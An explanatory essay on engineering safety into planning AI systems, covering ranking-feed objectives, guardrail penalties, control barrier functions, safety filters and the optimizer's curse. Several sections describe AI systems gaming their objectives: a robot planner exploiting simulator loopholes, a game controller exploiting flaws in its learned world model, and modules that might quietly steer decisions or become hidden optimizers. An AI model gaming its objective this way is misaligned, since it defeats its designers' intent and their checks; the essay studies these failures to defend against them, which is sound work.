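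A policy trained to imitate a planner can violate a guardrail that all of the planner's own plans respect. Suppose the soup-carrying robot's planner passes a child on the left in half of the training cases and on the right in the other half. A policy trained on squared error will average the two routes and steer straight at the child, just as the earlier network output 0 when the correct roots were 2 and −2. More flexible policies can represent both routes, but their designers still have to show that the policy never produces a dangerous mixture of them.

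Engineers could keep a guarantee if they could prove that the policy's errors never exceed a certain size. The tube-based control design in the earlier example tolerated disturbances of up to 0.2. If the policy's action never differed from the planner's by more than 0.2, and there were no other disturbances, engineers could treat the difference as a disturbance and tighten the limits in the same way. A low average error in testing would not be enough, because the guarantee depends on the worst case.

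Training a policy to imitate the planner also removes the main practical advantage of an explicit objective, because editing the objective has no effect on the policy until someone generates new plans and retrains it. Inspecting the objective would show what the planner minimizes, but the policy could still reflect an older version. A safety case based on the planner would also have to show that the policy copies it accurately.

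Designers can keep the objective and still save much of the computation by having a learned policy supply the planner's first guess, called a *warm start*. Assran and colleagues suggest this as a way to speed up V-JEPA 2-AC. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that checking a policy's proposals can also take little computation. On AntMaze, a small set of proposals raised the success rate from 44.7 to 68.7 percent, while the computation rose from 0.25 to 0.36 trillion calculations per attempt. If other systems behave similarly, the need for speed is a poor reason to let a robot act without first scoring its plans.

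Guardrail terms could be part of that score. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines learned world models with robust model predictive control to seek probabilistic safety guarantees. But a system that only picks its best-scoring proposal will still carry out a dangerous one if all of them are dangerous. It would also need a hard constraint that can reject every proposal, and a backup action for that case.

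## Does reading the objective tell people what the system will do?

The best argument for inspection is about plans more than objectives. A planner with a world model predicts what will happen before it acts, so people or a monitoring program can check the prediction first. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov (2022) suggests checking that a plan contains no catastrophic states before the system carries it out. A comment under the post adds that each action has a clear causal explanation: the model predicted it would lead to a low-cost state. To explain a trained policy's action this way, researchers would have to decode the policy's internal activity.

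Vendrov's check works only if people can understand the world model's internal states. Vendrov also doesn't expect anyone to predict from the design whether the system will be safe, because its behavior emerges from simple drives interacting with a very capable world model. Vendrov compares this to self-driving cars, whose engineers can understand and debug each component but still need extensive testing to learn how the components work together on real roads.

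Knowing which component is which helps even if all of them are opaque, as Steven Byrnes points out in the comments on Byrnes (2023), *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The world model and the critic may each consist of uninterpretable numbers, but engineers know where each is stored, what it is for and how training changes it. They could, for instance, freeze the critic while the world model keeps learning, or record the critic's score for every plan.

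How much people learn from the objective itself depends on whether they read a hand-written term, a weight or one of the learned parts.

### Hand-written terms

A hand-written term shows what the system measures and which values count as better. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) built a robot controller from such terms, including the height of the robot's body and the distance between its hand and an object. A language model expands a user's typed instruction into a description of the movement. A second language model turns the description into code that sets targets for the terms, and a model predictive controller searches for actions that meet them. For "turn on the faucet", the targets are a small distance between the palm and the handle, and a fully open faucet.

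The system solved 90 percent of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50 percent for a version in which the language model combined ready-made skills. Users could also correct it while it ran. In one demonstration, they got a four-legged robot to moonwalk on its hind legs in four instructions. In the last, they explained that a moonwalk means walking backward while the feet swing as if moving forward, and set a speed of half a metre per second. This is good evidence that people can edit an objective without retraining anything. But the users made their corrections after watching the robot move, so the demonstration is weaker evidence that they could have predicted the movement from the code.

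Even when an objective accurately states what the user wants, a reader may need to know how the system searches to predict that it will fail. When Yu and colleagues left out the language model that describes the movement, the remaining model often wrote an objective with a term for a drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. The system could then fail to open the drawer, probably because its search looks only a short way ahead. If none of the movements it tries opens the drawer, they all get about the same score, and without a term for reaching the handle, nothing guides the hand towards it.

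### Weights between terms

Weights show how much of one thing the system will give up for another. Social media companies use them to choose posts for billions of people. When someone opens a feed, the ranking system predicts how likely they are to like, share or reply to each available post. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring posts first.

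In 2017 Facebook set the weight of each emoji reaction, including the angry one, at five times that of a like. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, used leaked company documents to trace what happened to the angry reaction:

| Date | Value of one angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

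At the time, only Facebook's employees could read these weights. The company had said publicly only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". One employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts might bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news.

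No one could have told from the weight alone what the system would do. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have added only about 3 percent as much to posts' scores as the likes did. They mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts, and employees could discover that only by studying the posts.

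Once Facebook had the evidence, it set the weight to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Because the formula was explicit, engineers could make this change by editing one number, without first building a reliable detector for toxic posts. Even so, the company was slow to act, and managers had rejected earlier proposals to lower the weight.

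Another Facebook rule was easy to read but misleading. The system could demote a harmful post by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred points, so this would normally push a post far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion points, which was enough for the top of the feed even after halving.

### What Twitter's published formula revealed

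Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and published the weights separately. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights as 13.5 for a predicted reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. If nothing else differed, a post with a 2 percent chance of a reply would score 0.27, and a post with a 40 percent chance of a like would score only 0.2.

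Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered the formula the most important part of the release. He notes in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that the formula gave a high weight to negative feedback, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. The code also showed that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. But nobody outside the company could work out how many more people would see those posts, because that depends on the competing posts and on how users respond.

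Twitter did not release its trained models or the data behind them because that would have violated users' privacy. Outsiders therefore couldn't calculate the probabilities that the weights multiply, or explain why a particular user saw a particular post. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) notes that researchers could not replicate the main ranking network. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that knowing which factors a ranking system considers is different from understanding how it shapes users' experience over time.

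*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit from the month before the release, measured effects that the formula leaves out. It compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they preferred the political tweets from the other list.

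The published formula has no term for anger or political hostility, but Milli and colleagues predicted both effects before they collected any data. They based these predictions on the fact that the ranking optimizes engagement and on earlier research into what people engage with. They also predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring people back to the site. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Knowing the objective gave the researchers good hypotheses, but they needed the audit to find out which were right.

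Changing the objective can also have unexpected effects. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so the results might differ in a real feed ranked this way.

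Experts can also interpret the same weight in opposite ways. The weight of 13.5 on replies doesn't distinguish thoughtful replies from outraged ones. Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, because writing one takes more effort than clicking a button. In their data, among tweets with the same total number of responses, replies made up 33 percent of responses for low-credibility sources and 46 percent for high-credibility sources. On this view, the large weight on replies should help good information. But Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users which found that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and that X's feed was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's own values.

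In August 2026, X published new ranking weights, cutting the weight on replies to 5. Li and Gao had rebuilt the 2023 ranking system in a simulation, where changing the weights barely reduced the advantage of low-credibility tweets and sometimes increased it. They attribute this to the formula adding its terms together, which lets many likes make up for a lack of replies. In their simulation, holding back a tweet's score until the system predicts enough replies and quotes reduced the advantage without lowering total engagement. Outsiders could rebuild the formula and try alternatives because it had been published. The result depends on how well the simulated users resemble real ones, and on whether replies are as thoughtful as Li and Gao assume.

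Some effects are even less related to anything in the formula. Nature Asia (2026) reports an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the algorithmic feed made users' political opinions more conservative. The shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed.

### Specification gaming

Sometimes a system scores well on the objective as written by doing something its designers didn't want. AI researchers call this specification gaming. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of YouTube, which until 2012 ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Misleading and sexualized thumbnails attracted clicks and became ubiquitous. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, so that a video people abandoned after a few seconds would score low.

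People who use a feed often find loopholes in its ranking objective, and the ranking system rewards them for using these loopholes. Facebook once counted any comment as 15 likes, even a single full stop, and people posted full stops to push posts up the feed. Facebook eventually stopped counting single-character comments.

A robot's planner can find a loophole on its own. Yu and colleagues' planner found fast, dexterous movements that completed tasks in simulation but that real robots could not perform. The objective had no term for keeping speeds manageable, and the simulator allowed the movements, so both contributed to the problem. Before running the system on a real arm, the researchers added terms that penalized fast movement of the joints, the hand and objects.

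In all these cases the missing requirement seems obvious afterwards, and the designers could fix the problem by editing the objective. Finding it beforehand is much harder, because a reader has to think of everything the objective leaves out. Designers can discover the omission by watching what happens when the system is a recommender or a simulated robot, but not when the first failure would be a catastrophe.

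### Learned terms and learned inputs

A term with a simple name may contain a trained network. LeCun's empathy term, for example, would need a joy detector. In Byrnes's sketch of how to build one, people would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers would then freeze the network and place it in the intrinsic cost.

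Someone inspecting this term could read the questions, the weights and the ratings, but could not tell from them how the network would score unfamiliar scenes that a search may reach. Even if the network were perfectly accurate, a bad outcome might still score well. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, and they praise it for continuing. An accurate network could rate this scene 10 for joy, 10 for praise and 0 for pain.

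The critic is harder to interpret than a classifier because it predicts future outcomes. The robot that once ran out of battery in the garden would have no written rule about gardens. Engineers could discover what its critic had learned only by giving it many different states and comparing the scores. This test is useful but covers only the states they think to try.

Even a hand-written term can fail if the learned state it depends on changes. Suppose the third number in a robot's state measures the distance to the nearest person, and a fixed term penalizes values below 1. If the perception module keeps learning, the third number may come to mean something else. The formula would stay the same, so anyone reading it would still think it protected people. Byrnes raises this problem in the comments. Another commenter suggests changing the world model only slowly or between versions, so that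 people and the other modules can keep up. The same commenter also suggests training separate networks to translate the model's states into text. A translation would help people check plans as Vendrov proposes, but they would first have to establish that it was accurate.

### Whether modules keep their roles

Inspection also depends on each module doing only its labeled job. Vendrov worries that the world model or the configurator could learn an implicit policy, especially if designers train the whole system together. Suppose training adjusts the world model to improve the robot's results as well as the model's predictions. The model could then learn to predict damage whenever a plan goes through the garden, because robots that stayed out of the garden did better. The planner would avoid the garden and explain its choice with what looked like an ordinary prediction, but the world model would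 in effect have made the decision.

In a more extreme case, a module could become a mesa-optimizer, with its own search and objective. One commenter on Vendrov's post thinks this is less likely in LeCun's design than in a trained policy, because training produces a hidden planner when planning helps and nothing else provides it, and this system already has a planner. Another replies that each module has its own task and might do it better by optimizing. The first argument is a reasonable one against a complete second planner forming. It is less reassuring about the garden example, because a biased prediction requires no search and can still improve the robot's results.

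Byrnes also considers a hidden planner unlikely in this kind of system, and thinks designers can guard against it. Byrnes worries most that every module will do what its label describes and the planner will still find a harmful plan that the cost module scores well. A commenter responds that people should pay less attention to the labels and more to how each part was trained, since an actor and a critic may each develop a partial model of the world.

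A module's training record is more informative than its label. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor only to predict, without any reward, so its training did not favor predictions that steer the robot. Designers who train the modules together lose that assurance, but they can still compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the predictions are steering the robot, their errors should lean in a consistent direction. This test works only for actions the robot takes. If a false prediction keeps the robot out of the garden, the robot never collects the data that would show the prediction was false.

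## Do guardrail costs hold under optimization?

Whether a guardrail term holds depends partly on how much the planner gains on the task by breaking it, so someone can understand the term correctly and still misjudge this.

### A guardrail cost is a price

Suppose a planner chooses one number, *x*. The task cost is (*x* − 3)², which is lowest at *x* = 3, but the designers want *x* to go no higher than 2. If they add a squared penalty, *w*(*x* − 2)², whenever *x* is above 2, the total cost is lowest at *x* = 2 + 1/(1 + *w*). A weight of 9 gives 2.1 and a weight of 99 gives 2.01, but no finite weight gives exactly 2. Just above 2, the penalty is almost flat while the task cost falls at a rate of about 2, so a small enough violation always lowers the total.

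A linear penalty, *w*(*x* − 2), has the same slope however small the violation is. With a weight of 1, the planner chooses 2.5. With a weight of 2 or more, it chooses exactly 2. Engineers call this an exact penalty because a finite weight gives the same answer as a hard limit.

The threshold of 2 is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best possible task cost falls as the limit is relaxed. Moving the limit from 2 to 2.1, for example, lowers the task cost from 1 to 0.81, or by nearly 2 per unit. A linear penalty holds if its weight is at least as large as the multiplier. But the multiplier depends on the task as well as the limit:

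| Task cost | Multiplier of the limit at 2 | Choice of *x* with a linear weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (*x* − 3)² | 2 | 2 |
| (*x* − 5)² | 6 | 4 |
| 10(*x* − 3)² | 20 | 2.9 |

The only change in the last row is that the task term is multiplied by ten. The guardrail term is the same in every row, but the guardrail holds in only one. LeCun's designers would therefore need a guardrail weight larger than the multiplier of any task a user might later set. A very large weight makes the penalty steep, which makes gradient descent unstable unless its steps are tiny.

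Control engineers often write a soft limit with a slack variable, *s*. They require *x* to be at most 2 + *s*, where *s* can't be negative, and add *ws* to the cost. This is equivalent to the linear penalty, but many solvers handle it more easily, and *s* shows directly how far a plan exceeds the limit. The planner can still exceed the limit when doing so reduces the rest of the cost by more than *ws*.

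Penalties used in training can fail in a similar way. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a green block from between two red ones. The reward included a penalty for knocking over a red block, and the researchers tried a range of weights for that penalty. The trained policy still knocked one over in 36 percent of 50 runs. The researchers say more tuning might have helped but is notoriously tedious.

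### When no plan is allowed

A planner cannot violate a hard constraint in exchange for better task performance. With a hard limit at 2, the planner chooses 2 for every task in the table. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to adaptive cruise control. The controller treats a safe distance to the car ahead as a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed as a soft one. If the car ahead is slower than that speed, the controller slows down to keep the distance safe.

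Sometimes no plan satisfies every hard constraint. Lee's cart, for example, had 0.15 metres left and needed 0.25 to stop. A solver with only hard constraints then returns no action, although the system urgently needs one. Designers can soften the constraints for such emergencies, but if they add the penalty for violations to the task cost, the solver can again trade a violation for better task performance.

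*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) avoids this by solving two problems in order. The first ignores the task and finds the smallest violation the system can achieve. The second treats that violation as the new limit and finds the action closest to the task controller's choice. Suppose that in the example above *x* can't physically go below 2.5. The first problem gives a slack of 0.5 and the second gives *x* = 2.5, even when the task term is ten times larger. A linear penalty of weight 2 would again have allowed 2.9.

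A simple version of this method always returns an action, but may never bring the system back within its limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits along the plan and add a condition on its last state. They prove that the violation then shrinks from one step to the next, until the original problem has a solution again. The proof applies to starting states in a certain region and assumes the model is accurate during the recovery.

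### Control barrier functions

A safety filter sits between a task controller and the machine, and changes the controller's action only when necessary. It should intervene while the system can still be kept safe. One kind uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is zero or positive in states from which the system can stay safe.

Lee's cart can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, so it needs at least *v*²/4 metres to stop from speed *v*. If *d* is the distance left before the cart comes too close to the wall, a suitable barrier function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/4, the margin that would remain after full braking. When the cart is moving at 1 metre per second with 0.15 metres left, *h* is −0.1 metres.

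The filter then works as follows:

1. The task controller proposes an action.
2. The filter calculates how fast *h* would change under each possible action.
3. It rules out actions that would make *h* fall faster than α*h* per second, where α is a positive number that the designers choose.
4. It carries out the remaining action that is closest to the proposal.

As *h* approaches zero, its permitted rate of decline also approaches zero, so *h* never becomes negative. With α = 2 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the rule for the cart is that its acceleration can be at most 4*h* − 2:

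| Distance left (m) | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −2 (full braking) |

If the task controller proposes an acceleration of 0.5, the filter allows it at 1 metre but replaces it with moderate braking at half a metre. For many machines, step 4 is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve very quickly.

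The guarantee assumes that the system starts with *h* at zero or above, that the sensors and the model are accurate, and that a permitted action always exists. If worn brakes can slow the cart by only 1 metre per second squared, it needs half a metre to stop. At 0.4 metres it can no longer avoid coming too close, but the formula still gives a margin of 0.15. Even with a correct model, safety limits and motor limits can conflict. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derived tests for where such a filter will always have a permitted action, but only for linear systems.

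Finding a valid barrier function is usually the hardest part. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to find one, using a simulated car that had to stay on a racetrack. The car's state has only five variables, so the largest possible safe set can be computed on a grid. A filter based on that set prevented collisions in all 100 runs. Three barrier functions built by classical methods prevented them in 68, 73 and 86 percent of runs.

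These filters didn't meet the theorems' conditions, so their failures don't contradict the theorems. The lowest-scoring function accounted for the track's edges but not the car's speed limits. For another function, the engineers combined several valid conditions into one that might not be valid. Neither of these two filters enforced the limits on the car's controls. Neural networks trained to act as barrier functions or to estimate the safe set did much better, at 99 to 100 percent, but a trained network has no guarantee until someone verifies it.

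### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for the safe set. It checks each action by looking for a plan that would keep the system safe afterwards, much as a driver might pull out only after seeing a gap to return to. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one for reinforcement learning, where a policy must try out actions before it knows which are dangerous:

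1. The learning policy proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a backup plan that starts as close as possible to that action, obeys every limit, avoids regions where the model is unreliable, and ends in a set of states known to be safe.
3. If it finds such a plan, it carries out the first action. When the proposal is safe, this is the proposal itself.
4. If it finds none, it falls back on the rest of the last successful plan, replanning over a shorter and shorter horizon.
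5. When the system reaches the known safe set, a simple controller designed for that set takes over.

The filter always has a fallback because it never takes a step without first finding a way to reach safety. Its objective measures only how far its action is from the proposed one, and the limits are hard constraints, so a more valuable task can't make the filter violate them.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the system stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability. They assume that a backup plan exists at the start, that the final set is safe, and that feedback can pull the system back towards a planned path. They also assume that the model's errors stay below a sufficiently small bound with the chosen probability. The filter allows for those errors by tightening the limits more for later steps of the plan.

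In their simulated test, a policy learned to swing a pendulum from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts and never broke the limit, whereas the same learning method broke it without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. The researchers chose the amount of tightening by simulation, so the demonstration rests partly on testing and not only on the proof.

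Safety filters work with both planners and trained policies. A filter could provide the guardrail check missing from LeCun's Mode 1, or from a policy unrelated to LeCun's design. The filter is itself a small run-time optimizer, so this is evidence for using explicit optimization to enforce limits, but much weaker evidence that the whole system should be a planner. Chemical plants already separate enforcing safety limits from running the process, with shutdown systems that don't depend on the main controller.

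### Filters in learned representations

Nobody can write a formula for a bag of sweets about to spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy built a filter that learns both what a failure looks like and what leads to one. They first train a world model on recordings from a robot's cameras. People label the images that show a failure, and a classifier learns to give those states a negative score. The system then practises inside the world model to learn a safety value, *V*, for each state *z*:

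*V*(*z*) = the smaller of the state's own score and the highest *V* that any action can reach next.

A negative value means that, according to the model, the robot will fail whatever it does. The same training also produces a backup policy for keeping the value high. In one test with the coloured blocks, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

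During use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and switches to the backup policy if the value would be too low. The filter reduced the share of runs in which the policy knocked over red blocks from 36 percent to 20 percent, and the policy lifted the green block safely in all the other runs. An alternative filter, which rejects actions whose estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold, reduced the rate to 22 percent on its stricter setting but left the task unfinished in 70 percent of runs.

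Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. They used a policy trained on bags they had secretly sealed, so it had learned to lift them by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one Skittle. The filter also prevented spills from bags of other colours. It failed with some M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image encoder recognized these bags as similar, but that the world model couldn't predict how they would move.

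At best, the theory behind the filter would guarantee that the robot does all it can to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". In practice the method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value may each be wrong. The world model must also be trained on some failures before it can predict them, and the researchers' data included 150 recordings of spills.

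Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a gap in the data can mislead the filter. In one example, a simulated car drove into a forbidden area missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. To prevent this, they train several networks to predict the same next state, and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid.

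In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the task policy failed in 41 percent without a filter, 30 percent with the earlier filter and 20 percent with the new one. But the new filter overrode 38 percent of actions, compared with 7 percent for the earlier one, and the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1 to 8 percent. Seo and colleagues can calibrate the disagreement test statistically on familiar data, but they offer no guarantee for the system as a whole.

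### Filters for language-model agents

Most guardrails for language models classify requests or answers and refuse the harmful ones. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues point out that refusing can be dangerous when an agent is steering a car. They trained a small, one-billion-parameter language model as a safety filter that detects danger and proposes a way out. The filter reads a text description of the situation, but they define failure by outcomes. For a shopping agent, the safety score is the budget minus the total in the cart.

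On a simulated driving task, the filter's own recovery policy reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs and failed in 19 percent. A version given the exact positions of the car and obstacles reached it in 85 percent, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, in 40 percent. But the learned filter was overconfident and flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail.

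The shopping agent had to get its cart under $50 by removing at most five items, so removing the wrong ones early could make success impossible. The filter succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. In a third task, the filter could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model, and failures fell from 55 to 25 percent. With a driver that acted only on advice that sounded urgent, failures fell less, from 68 to 57 percent, even though the researchers had given the filter the correct steering direction.

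A conventional guardrail for driving agents had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which is impossible with a real moving car. Pandya and colleagues note that each of their filters is trained for one fixed definition of safety, and that their method needs a simulator that can reliably determine whether an outcome was safe. No such simulator exists for many of the tasks people want agents to do.

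### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Bengio and Russell, propose extending this kind of guarantee to AI in general. Their approach combines a mathematical world model with a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as an upper bound on the chance of a serious accident.

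The advantage is that people could check the proof without understanding the AI system. A trained policy could be opaque, as long as the verifier proved each action acceptable or a filter replaced that action. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on LeCun's architecture, although it uses two of the same elements.

One objection is that nobody knows how to write the specification. "Keep at least a metre from people" is easy to state, but "do no serious harm" has no agreed mathematical form, and a learned substitute such as a joy detector can be fooled. Another is that the world model would have to cover whatever the system can affect. For a car on a closed track, that is mostly tyres and steering, but for an agent that writes emails or designs molecules, it includes human behaviour and biology. Supporters can reply that the model needn't be exact if it allows for every outcome that could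 occur. This works when the range of outcomes is narrow, but if the model must allow for almost anything, the verifier can approve almost no useful actions.

A third objection, that proofs about large neural networks take too much work, is somewhat weaker now that AI systems can prove difficult theorems. Engineers can also verify a trained safety filter without analyzing all its internal calculations. One method checks the barrier condition at many states and uses a limit on how fast its value can change to cover the states in between. This gives a worst-case guarantee but requires known dynamics. Another method, which takes less computation, runs many simulations and uses the number of failures to calculate a statistical bound on the failure rate.

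Wang and colleagues used the statistical method on a more realistic simulated racing car with seven state variables. They simulated a million starting states for two seconds each. Depending on the filter, they could certify between 21 and 51 percent of the drivable region. Within the certified part, at most 1 percent of starting states may still lead to failure. The chance that this bound is wrong because of an unlucky sample is one in ten billion.

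That tiny figure covers only the chance of an unlucky sample of starting states. It doesn't include the chance that the tyre model is wrong, the track is wet or a failure happens in the third second. The specification covers only the edges of the track and the car's own limits, so the certificate would still be mathematically valid if the car hit a person on the track.

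## What happens when the optimizer finds errors in its model or its costs?

A guardrail with the right wording and enough weight can still fail if the system misjudges which plans would break it. Every learned model misjudges some plans. Planning makes these mistakes matter more because the planner compares many plans and tends to choose one it has overrated.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten investments are all worth 0, and an analyst's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. If the analyst picks the investment with the highest estimate, he expects about 1.5 on average and gets 0. With 100 investments the highest estimate averages about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

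*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed when the estimates are imperfect. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses the same effect to explain why the checkout lane someone chooses turns out to be slow or a second date turns out to be dull.

The disappointment shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73 percent of the time, but the estimate for the chosen option is still 0.54 too high on average. The original paper gave this overestimate as 0.22, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a consultant noticed the error.

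For a planner that minimizes cost, the curse makes the chosen plan's predicted cost too low. LeWorldModel's planner, for example, simulates up to 9,000 plans for one decision. If those plans were equally good and their errors independent, the chosen plan's predicted cost would be too low by an average of about 3.8 standard deviations of the error. The real figure is lower because similar plans have similar errors.

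If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the best estimate is usually still the best choice, even if it turns out worse than estimated. The optimizer makes worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others, because the unreliable ones include the most extreme values and it chooses those options too often.

The standard remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes how the true values of such options usually vary, and moves each estimate towards the prior's mean. If true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the corrected estimate is the original multiplied by 1/(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of that estimate's error. An estimate of 3 with *s* = 2 falls to 0.6, while an estimate of 1 with *s* = 0.5 falls only to 0.8, so the second option now ranks higher. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the corrected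 estimate for the top-ranked option is right on average, however many options were compared.

If the prior or the assumed error size is wrong, the correction can fail badly. With the 1,000 worthless investments, an analyst who uses the same prior would halve the winning estimate from 3.2 to 1.6, though the true value is 0. Misjudging the size of the errors is just as serious. If the analyst thinks the estimate of 3 also has *s* = 0.5, it falls only to 2.4 and wins again. A planner that searches widely will tend to find plans whose error its designers have underestimated.

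### Errors that a search seeks out

The analyst chose from a fixed list of investments, but a planner also creates its options, changing each plan in whatever way improves the score. If a scoring mistake raises the scores of some plans, the search moves towards them just as it would towards good ones.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave an early demonstration with image classifiers. The search started with random images, altered them at random and kept each change that raised a network's confidence that the image showed, say, the digit 3. The network misclassified fewer than 1 percent of ordinary handwritten digits, but in fewer than 50 rounds the search produced images that looked like static and the network labelled them as digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence.

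A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool. A search that changed individual pixels reached a median confidence of only 22 percent after 20,000 rounds, but one that built images from regular patterns reached 88 percent after 5,000. Many of the patterned images contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. This was enough to distinguish baseballs from everything else in the training photographs, so the network did not have to learn the rest of the ball.

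Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the digit network with the fooling images added to its training data as a separate class. The new network recognized the old fooling images, but the search found new ones, even after they repeated this process many times.

A learned simulator can have the same weakness. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model on recordings of a video game in which the player must dodge fireballs. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the world model, scoring it by how many time steps it survived. The controller learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed, but these tricks didn't work in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the name "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

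Ha and Schmidhuber could make the simulator less predictable by raising a setting called the temperature, which adds randomness to its predictions:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves score 210 in the real game, so the controller with the nearly perfect simulated score had learned nothing useful for playing it. Adding randomness to the model's predictions helped because a trick that depends on one exact prediction stops working when the prediction varies. Too much randomness lowered the real score again.

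The controller was a trained policy that did no planning in the real game. The exploitation happened during training, so replacing a planner with a policy doesn't avoid the problem if the policy learns from the same faulty model. But designers can test a finished policy and discover that it scores 193, whereas a planner runs a new search in each situation and may find an error that no test revealed.

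### Training a world model against its own planner

An obvious defence is to let the planner search, see where its plans really lead, and train the world model on the results. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with their gradient-based planner, which had reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the true one. They ran the planner's actions in an accurate simulator, added the resulting states to the training data and retrained the model. The table compares this with the worst-case training described earlier, on inputs altered to make the model's predictions as bad as possible. It gives success rates in percent:

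| Task | Gradient search, original model | After training on the planner's states | After training on worst-case inputs | Cross-entropy search, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

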